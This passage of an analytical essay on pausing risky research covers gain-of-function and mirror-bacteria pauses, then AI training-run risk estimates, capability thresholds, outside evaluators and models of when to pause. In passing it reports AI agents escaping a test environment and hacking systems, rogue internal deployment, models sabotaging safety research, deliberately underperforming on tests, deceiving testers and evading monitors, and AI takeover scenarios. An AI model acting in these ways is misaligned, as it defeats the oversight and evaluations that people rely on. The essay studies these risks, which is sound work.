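Sunstein quotes a federal circular, in force until 2023, that advised American agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has costs. He adds that the lack of information that makes delay attractive usually makes its costs hard to calculate too.

In the example, pausing for the decisive test is worth 19 more than going ahead. If the experiment's results could also prevent another catastrophe with a loss of 10,000, going ahead would be better only if the delay raised the probability of that catastrophe by more than 0.19 percentage points. A delay could raise the probability that much during a war or a pandemic, but it is hard to imagine this for a collider experiment.

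### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals. Such work is one kind of "gain-of-function" research. The pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories. At the time, scientists' estimates of the chance that this research would start a pandemic differed by a factor of millions.

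This was a pause rather than a ban, because the government said it was waiting for an assessment of the risks and benefits and a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, carried out the main assessment, and a federal advisory board on biosecurity made recommendations in 2016. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let ten resume before it ended.

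Gryphon compared the risks of different kinds of experiment, but found the data on human error in laboratories too poor to predict how often accidents would cause infections. Its assessment therefore left open the question on which critics and defenders of the research had disagreed most. A three-year wait could not have settled it, because serious accidents are rare and laboratories had no complete system for reporting them.

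The pause produced a new safeguard. When NIH lifted it in December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review for proposals likely to create or use enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens. The value of the pause therefore depended mostly on how much this review reduced the danger. That is hard to judge, because the department kept most of the process confidential. It approved two influenza projects, one involving Fouchier's laboratory, and the public learned of the approvals from a news report in 2019.

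The dispute continued despite the policy, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a stricter policy. Both pauses applied to government money, so neither could by itself stop research that other countries or private companies paid for. Any estimate of what such a pause achieves has to include the chance that the same experiment goes ahead elsewhere, perhaps with weaker precautions.

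### The call not to build mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror-image bacteria, artificial organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. The scientists feared that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail against these bacteria, and that an escaped strain could spread around the world. They asked researchers not to create them, and funders not to support attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe.

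Nobody could build a mirror bacterium when the warning appeared, and its authors thought the ability was at least a decade away. Little was therefore lost by stopping early. It interrupted no existing treatment or product, and the authors supported continued work on mirror-image molecules, which may be useful in medicine. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells themselves and gave up that goal, which is good evidence that they believed their own warning.

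The case comes unusually close to meeting Gardiner's conditions. No one has a reliable probability, the worst outcome is unacceptable, specialists take the mechanism seriously, and society gives up little for now. The case also does well on Steel's test, since nobody has described a comparable catastrophe that would follow from not building these organisms. Influenza research fits Gardiner's conditions and Steel's test less well, because its defenders expect it to help prevent pandemics.

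Expected value also favors waiting, as long as research that creates no mirror organism can still produce useful evidence. The call has no end date, but it specifies the evidence that would lift it, so it is a pause in the sense used here, though it will work as a ban if that evidence never comes. It also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

At the start of 2026, the call not to create mirror bacteria still relied on voluntary restraint. Nobody had announced making one, and no international treaty forbade it. Scientists had met in Paris and Manchester during 2025 to discuss what to do next, and the hardest question was how early to stop, because some of the research that could lead to mirror bacteria also has legitimate uses. Stopping just short of the finished organism would leave that research alone, but it would also let the work advance until one laboratory could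 quickly finish the rest. Stopping much earlier would be safer but would block more legitimate research.

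## Estimating the risk of a large AI training run

Scientists gave up on mirror bacteria before anyone could build one, but AI companies are already running the experiments that worry many of their employees. More than 1,000 of those employees signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow the experiments down. Each experiment is a training run, which uses large amounts of computing power to produce an AI model by adjusting it on data.

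A model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. During pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next word in a passage of text, and software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour led to success.

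Pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every word or word fragment in the data. With 400 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments, the total is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which keeps 16,000 specialised chips busy for about two months.

### Harm before release

During pre-training, the model only predicts text, and its predictions don't affect anything outside the training process. But during reinforcement learning and testing, developers let the model run programs, use tools and sometimes reach the internet. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

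Companies also use models internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, focused mainly on "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company start operating outside its control.

A model can also be stolen before it is released, and anyone who copies the weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that thieves could instead take the company's methods and use them to build a dangerous model that the company had never built.

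A finished model can also help to build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the speed of recent progress as one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown. According to IFP, an American policy institute, there is good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but people know less about how much this automation will speed up development or what risks will follow. One fear is that a model with aims its developers did not intend could sabotage safety research or pass those aims on to the next model.

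The economist Li Gan separates two kinds of danger in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). State risk grows with the time spent in a situation, since every month of using a capable model gives it more chances to escape or do damage. Step risk comes from moving to a new situation, in this case training a stronger model, and going slowly does not reduce it. Gan assumes that each accounts for half the danger, but nobody has measured either.

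Anyone who estimates the risk of a training run should therefore specify whether the estimate covers the run itself, the company's later use of the model, or the stronger models that follow. The best-known estimates are for the risk from advanced AI as a whole over years or decades, and nobody has a reliable way to divide that risk among individual runs.

### Which collider methods carry over

The strongest evidence about collider risk came from similar collisions in nature, but AI training has no natural equivalent. Physicists could also use theory to calculate how fast a fireball loses energy or how quickly a black hole could grow. No comparable theory predicts a model's behavior from its training data, so nobody can calculate a bound on the risk by making pessimistic assumptions about each quantity.

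One substitute is a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to provide a starting estimate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects several for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. Choosing among them is difficult. The risk looks much higher if advanced AI is grouped with cases where a more capable species arrived in a habitat than if it is grouped with other new technologies, none of which has killed a large share of humanity.

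Safe trials provide only a little evidence that the next run will be safe. If companies had completed 100 large training runs without a catastrophe, the 3/n rule would put the risk below 3 percent per run. Even that weak bound would apply only to models much like the earlier ones, and companies start new runs to get models with new abilities.

Chains of conditions, event trees and expert judgement can still be used to estimate the risk of an AI training run. These methods can rarely support very small probabilities, but most published estimates for AI are at least 1 percent. This weakness and the chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed therefore both matter less than they did for colliders.

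### Surveys and forecasting groups

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, it asked them to estimate the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and remains an assistant to human workers. In the other, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

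| Catastrophe happens by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

These figures are recent, and the survey question is unusually clear, but it counts only deaths. It would therefore exclude a permanent AI takeover that left everyone alive, which is a catastrophe as defined here. A median also does not show how much the experts disagree.

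Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong records on ordinary questions, estimated a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Misaligned AI has aims its developers did not intend. The figure combined the estimates of eleven members, which ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. Among the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, the combined estimate was 14 percent.

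The method of averaging affects the estimate. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose one forecaster says 1 percent and another says 50 percent. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean is about 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 percent. A simple average would be 25.5 percent.

The forecasts date from September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Samotsvety published them without the members' reasons. The members' track records show that they are good at forecasting questions that resolve within months or a few years, but provide much less evidence about how well they can forecast a single event that might happen at any time before 2100.

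### The 75 percent scenario

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, gives a much higher figure. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it estimates the risk during the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. If companies went through this period at full speed, the group estimates that it would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Under the group's preferred regulations, the chance would be about 40 percent.

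The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example", as figures that future risk assessors might produce, and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. The 75 percent figure is therefore illustrative and not based on a survey or calculation. Gan based an economic model on it, repeated the main calculation with 25 percent, and warned that the results were not estimated probabilities of catastrophe. A reader who saw those results elsewhere, reported to the nearest percentage point, could easily mistake them for measurements.

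The 75 percent and Samotsvety's 25 percent are compatible, because the first assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens, while the second includes the chance that it never does. Somebody who gave such a takeoff a one-in-three chance this century, and saw no danger otherwise, could accept both, since 1/3 × 75 percent is 25 percent. A better comparison with the 75 percent is Samotsvety's combined forecast of 38 percent for any existential catastrophe from AI, assuming that somebody develops AGI by 2070.

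In 2025 The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported that Max Tegmark wanted AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control.

### Step-by-step risk models

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to show where such a number could come from. Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, made public in 2021, breaks the danger into six conditions and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

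1. By 2070 people can build, at an affordable cost, highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans (65 percent).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80 percent).
3. Making such systems safe is much harder than making systems that are unsafe but still attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 percent).
5. This leads to humanity's permanent loss of power (40 percent).
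6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

A chain like this lets critics say exactly which step they reject. But modest differences of opinion change the result greatly. Someone who gives each of the six conditions a 60 percent probability gets an overall probability of 4.7 percent, while someone who gives each 90 percent gets 53 percent. Both would call every step likely, and no experiment has yet shown whose estimates are more accurate.

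Carlsmith's chain also describes only one route to disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat deliberate misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers as separate routes. They argue that multiplying the same list of factors for every route obscures how the routes differ. For example, people could lose control without any sudden disaster, by handing more and more decisions to AI. Each step on each route needs its own evidence, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate an overall probability.

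| Source | Event | Assumption | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10 percent of humanity within five years | Rapid progress by 2030 | By 2100 | 10 percent |
| Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI | No earlier catastrophe | By 2100 | 25 percent |
| Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI by 2070 | No end date | 38 percent |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | None | By 2070 | 5 percent |
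| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | Full-speed takeoff | 18 months | 75 percent, as an example |

No two rows describe the same event under the same assumption, so averaging the last column would produce a number with no clear meaning.

### What insurers and statisticians can measure

Insurance underwriters price scenarios such as an AI agent damaging a customer's systems, and the price implies a probability. Suppose an insurer charges $3 million a year to cover a $100 million loss and sets aside a third for costs and profit. It expects to pay out $2 million a year, so it puts the annual chance of the loss at about 2 percent. Unlike someone answering a survey, the insurer loses money if its estimate is too low.

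Insurance prices are almost useless for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. An insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so a disaster that does a million times more damage than the limit costs it no more than one that just reaches it. Insurers also avoid covering losses that could hit thousands of customers at once. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims. Insurance prices are more useful for the start of an event tree, where they can help estimate how often small accidents happen.

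Statisticians can estimate how often a model will produce a particular dangerous output, even if it never does so in testing. Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues described one method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They calculated the chance that a model would respond to each of many test prompts with a dangerous output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They found that the highest chance in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows.

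Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10^−9 chance of making the model misbehave, the worst of 1,000 has a 10^−6 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a chance of about 10^−1.8, or one in 60. A developer could therefore predict from 10,000 prompts that the model will probably misbehave once the public has sent it millions.

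In their tests, Jones and colleagues could forecast behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had examined. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, which may be false if somebody is deliberately looking for a weakness. It also requires the developer to specify the dangerous output in advance. It gives only the probability of that output, so estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires the rest of an event tree.

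### Capability thresholds instead of probabilities

AI companies seldom use any of these numbers to decide what to do. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability that trigger required safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might require stronger security once a model can help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Testers can observe this ability, unlike a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, by giving the model relevant tasks and seeing how well it performs.

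For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part. The participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk were lacking, and that companies might understate a risk, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit. They thought neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. There was little agreement on what a company should do after crossing a threshold, beyond disclosing it.

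The experts were divided over thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure, and the European Union's AI Act has a threshold at 10^25 operations. The run with 400 billion weights would use more than three times that. But developers can make a model more capable without using more computing power, so most participants opposed using such a threshold by itself to decide whether a model is too dangerous. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask directly whether thresholds are suitable at all, and that they may have implied in the survey that thresholds are.

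A capability threshold still depends on a judgement about acceptable risk. Suppose that, without safeguards, a model with a certain ability would have a one-in-100 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. A company that accepts a yearly risk of one in 10,000 needs safeguards that cut the risk a hundredfold, while a company that accepts one in 1,000 needs only a tenfold cut. If the company never states what risk it accepts, outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards are good enough.

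In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which scores the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it would accept. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but gave no way to measure them. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

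Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied its best competitor on each criterion. It would get 75 percent for governance but only 28 percent for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but they have few good examples of risk analysis to copy. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company might do better or worse in practice. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had also led the work on the framework that supplied the criteria.

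Capability thresholds have technical weaknesses too. Testers may not find everything a model can do, and a model may deliberately perform badly. Testing a finished model is also too late to prevent harm during its training. Westover compares waiting for a model to become dangerous with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

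The AI Futures Project would prefer governments to limit the risk itself, for example to less than 1 percent a month for each company. It admits that this is enormous compared with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Independent assessors would have to produce the estimates, and Westover doubts they could, because AI risk assessment is not a mature science. He expects commercial pressure and disputed judgements to lead to official approval of dangerous models.

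### Outside evaluators

Some assessors now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements are closer to what Kent wanted than CERN's, in which the laboratory's own theorists reviewed its collider. But the evaluators still depend on the companies for access.

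METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the sample size and question wording, among other things. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's next report, from August. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

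METR published that review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. On the same day it released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI doing research. At twice the earlier rate, four months brings as much progress as eight months did before, so a thorough review can be out of date when it appears.

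Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety concern, though the same information is commercially valuable. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe the important ones. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

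Because of these redactions, critics of METR's assessment cannot repeat most of its reasoning and have to rely on METR's judgement and independence. Kent could find the weaknesses in Brookhaven's safety case because its physicists had published their assumptions and arithmetic. METR's assessment measures the speed of progress, so converting a doubling of speed into a probability of catastrophe would require assumptions that cannot come from its measurements.

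### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Some critics think all such figures are misleading, because the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe has no settled meaning. When astronomers track an asteroid, each observation narrows the possible orbits, so people who started with different estimates of the chance of impact eventually have to agree. With AI, the evidence often fits rival theories equally well.

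Suppose a pessimist expects AI to become very dangerous eventually but gives a catastrophe only a 1 percent chance of happening this year, while an optimist gives it no chance. Someone who thinks each view is equally likely to be right would still give the pessimist's view 49.7 percent after a safe year. It would take 69 such years for the odds that the pessimist is right to halve, from 1 to 1 to 1 to 2. Other evidence can widen the disagreement, as when testers catch a model deceiving them and the pessimist concludes that the model is dangerous while the optimist concludes that the tests work.

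The event is also hard to define. The AI Futures Project points out that a takeover could happen in many small steps. Someone could say it has happened once a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only once more than a billion people have died. By the later point, governments might long since have lost the power to intervene. A permanent loss of control is even harder to define, because no observation could confirm that people will never regain it.

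An event can be unprecedented and still have a meaningful probability. Nobody had exploded an atomic bomb before Trinity, but Bethe could use what physicists knew about nuclei to judge that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Estimates of AI risk can likewise draw on evidence about how AI models behave, how well companies protect them and how governments respond to accidents. Reasonable people still reach different estimates from this evidence, but it can rule some out. Someone who claims the risk is one in a billion, for example, would need an argument as strong as the ones physicists had for colliders, and nobody has produced one for advanced AI.

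Critics can accept this and still object to treating 25 percent and 75 percent as measurements. Giving a range is more honest, and it may be enough for a decision if every figure in the range would justify the same action. Forecasters can also partly solve the problem of definition by choosing an early, observable sign of lost control, such as a company's inability to shut down its own models, and estimating the chance of that.

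Predictions about smaller events would help test rival theories. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035. Together these answers imply a chance of roughly 31 percent by 2035, which is soon enough to check. Before a training run starts, developers and their critics could write down what each would conclude if the model tried to copy its own weights or evade a monitor. If they expected different results, the run would help to show whose theory was better. If they expected the same result and disagreed only about what it meant, they would learn that before seeing the data.

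## Calculating whether to pause a training run, and for how long

People who agree about the risk of a training run can still disagree about whether to start it, because delay also does harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures that harm in lives lost. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and Bostrom expects a safe one to cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people now die every day. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is in no danger.

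### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the calculation has only two options. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. When the probability of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy if

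(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. This is the break-even rule with a benefit of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

The limit is so high because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the years people could expect from 40 to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 66.7 percent.

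### When to launch

A developer can also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk, but some people will die in the meantime. Let P be the probability that a launch kills everyone, and suppose safety research lowers P at a rate r. Let d be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and s the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent).

Waiting another year lowers the risk by about r × P. It also means a chance d of dying before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. The year of ordinary life in between is a small gain, worth a fraction s of a 1,400-year life. Waiting stops paying when

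r × P = d × (1 − P) − s,

which gives

P = (d − s) / (d + r).

If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105, so the best time to launch is when P has fallen to 0.0243/0.130, or about 19 percent. If P starts at 50 percent, that takes 9.4 years. The table covers other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20 percent | Wait if it starts at 50 percent |
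|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99 percent | 0.5 percent | 9.5 months | 11.9 months |

Long waits make sense when progress is moderate, while very slow or very fast progress favours an early launch. When progress is slow, a year's wait hardly lowers the risk, and 2.5 percent of people die during it. When progress is fast, most of the danger is gone within a year or two, so there is little reason to wait longer.

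These results assume that a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as one now. If people discount future years by 3 percent a year, most of a 1,400-year life counts for almost nothing, and the limit in the two-option calculation falls from 97 to 44 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research lowers it by 1 percent a year, this discounting lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years.

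Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a superintelligent system, because they can then test the system itself instead of weaker predecessors. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can run informative tests during the pause, they do better with a rule for responding to the results than with a fixed launch date. The gain is a form of quasi-option value.

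### Whose lives count

Using an average of 40 remaining years obscures a conflict of interest between people with less time left and people with more. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, then by the same formula someone with 10 years left should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom accepts this, and adds that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would usually make the best date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

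In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade people to count them. Bostrom says he considers only existing people and leaves the other perspective for later. Häggström still holds him responsible for publishing this half first, because a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he publishes the other.

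Häggström also complains that the calculation counts well-being and mostly leaves out what people want. He expects the average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Bostrom doesn't mention consent either. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

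Bostrom could reply that he has worked out what one moral view implies, and he writes in his paper that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. That is a fair defence of the mathematics but not of the comparison with surgery, because patients decide about their own operations and a developer who launches superintelligence decides for everybody.

The calculation also poses a problem for people who care only about those now alive. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. By this calculation, a launch is worthwhile even if it is certain to kill 97 percent of people, provided the remaining 3 percent go on to live 1,400 years, because 0.03 × 1,400 is 42 years per person, which is more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, so average life expectancy cannot be the only thing that matters to them.

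### Counting future generations

If what matters is whether humanity survives to have a long future, individual deaths during the wait no longer decide the date. The cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Bostrom credits Damon Binder with a simple model of this case from 2021. Let z be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Humanity must both survive until the launch and survive the launch itself, so waiting pays as long as the probability of a successful launch is growing by a larger percentage each year than z. It stops paying when

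r × P / (1 − P) = z, or P = z / (z + r).

This is almost exactly Bostrom's formula with the extinction rate in place of the individual death rate. If other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year and safety research lowers the risk from launching by 10 percent a year, the launch should wait until that risk is about 0.9 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes 38 years, compared with 9.4 if the calculation counts only living people. If asteroids were the only other danger, at 10^−8 a year, the launch should wait 147 years, until the risk was about one in 10 million.

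Even so, the condition never supports a permanent ban if z stays above some minimum and the launch has any chance of success, because something else would eventually destroy humanity. If we count only people now alive, better medicine lengthens the best wait. In Bostrom's example, it would rise from 9.4 years to 24 if ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200.

### The case for a global ban

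In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call on governments to enforce a global ban on advanced AI. The ban would cover training runs, computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. They think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom describes their proposed treaty as having no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

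Bostrom's formula supports Yudkowsky and Soares if their estimates are right, although he objects that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. If the risk is 99 percent and safety research cannot reduce it, the best choice is never to launch, even for people who care only about themselves. If safety research lowers that risk by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 58 years.

The rate of progress matters as much as the starting risk. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is only 16 years if only people alive today count, and 44 years if humanity's survival is what matters and other dangers pose a risk of 0.1 percent a year. To justify a ban with no end date, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need to claim that nobody can tell in advance when the problem will be solved. Otherwise, a pause with conditions for resuming would be better.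 But Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become permanent if each new group of decision-makers found its own reasons to wait.

### Slower is not always safer

Bostrom treats the launch as a single event, but a company that builds superintelligence will train many AI models on the way, each more capable than the last. A pause removes the step risk of training stronger models for as long as it lasts, but the state risk of using the existing ones continues.

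Suppose a development programme at full speed would add 0.2 to the cumulative hazard through state risk and 0.2 through step risk, for a total of 0.4 and a 33 percent probability of catastrophe. At half speed, the programme spends twice as long with each AI model, so state risk doubles to 0.4. Step risk stays at 0.2, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 45 percent. Going slower helps only if people use the extra time to make the AI models safer, and in this example that work has to cut both kinds of risk by more than a third.

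Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds this trade-off into an economic model of a leading AI company. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and it divides that power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. The hazard rate is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger at every later stage.

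Gan takes most of the numbers from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, in which 18 months at full speed carries a 75 percent risk, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes that three quarters of this hazard comes in the last three months, when the AI models are most capable.

### What one month is worth

At the start of the 18 months, the whole hazard of 1.386 still lies ahead. A month of safety research at the usual rate adds 0.086 to S, so a one-month pause saves about 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119. During that month the company still operates its first AI model, which adds 0.002 of hazard. The net value of the month is

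0.119 − 0.002 = 0.117.

A one-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent, and a twelve-month pause lowers it to 40 percent. This calculation assumes that the company then resumes exactly the path it would have followed without the pause.

A month's pause is worth less as development continues, because less danger lies ahead and the current AI model is more dangerous to keep. At the usual rate of safety research, a pause that starts after month 15.9 does more harm than good. If the company moves computing power from its halted capability research to safety research, a month's pause at the start is worth 0.255, more than twice its value at the usual rate, and pausing helps until month 16.7.

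Whether a pause helps doesn't depend on the full-speed risk being 75 percent. If that risk is 25 percent, a month's pause has about a fifth of the benefit and a fifth of the harm, so it is still worthwhile and lowers the risk to about 23 percent. An early pause would help even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive.

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so the value assigned to a month is a guess. Gan chose 0.086 so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's example figure for its preferred regulations.

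### A ceiling and a deadline

Regulators might want to promise both that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall too far behind a rival's. Gan asks when they can keep both promises. The limit on delay is 12 months at every stage. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, somewhat higher than the 1 percent in the AI Futures Project's example.

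Without any safety knowledge, keeping the last and most capable AI model in use would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Reducing the hazard to the ceiling requires 5.8 halvings. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months per halving, or about 17 months in total. Development can last at most 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay. At exactly 1 percent per company, the minimum productivity rises to 64 percent of Gan's assumption.

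Those conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the company also needs computing power to develop AI. Gan describes one policy that works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The company spends the first year on safety research alone. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research and finishes at month 30.

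At the 69 percent minimum, this policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the standard scenario. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the risk is 2 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If regulators can rule out safety research being less productive than Gan assumes, they can choose a milder policy that starts with seven and a half months of safety research. Customers then lose about 4 percent of the value over five years, and the risk is again 8 percent.

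The ceiling alone would not keep the total risk low. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policy has a low risk because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time and reaches it only at the end. A regulator who wants a low total risk should therefore limit the cumulative hazard as well.

Every figure here describes a scenario built on judgements. Another assumption is that the danger ends when the most capable AI model is finished, perhaps because that model helps to control its successors. If the danger continues, the totals leave out everything that happens afterwards.

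### An early or a late pause

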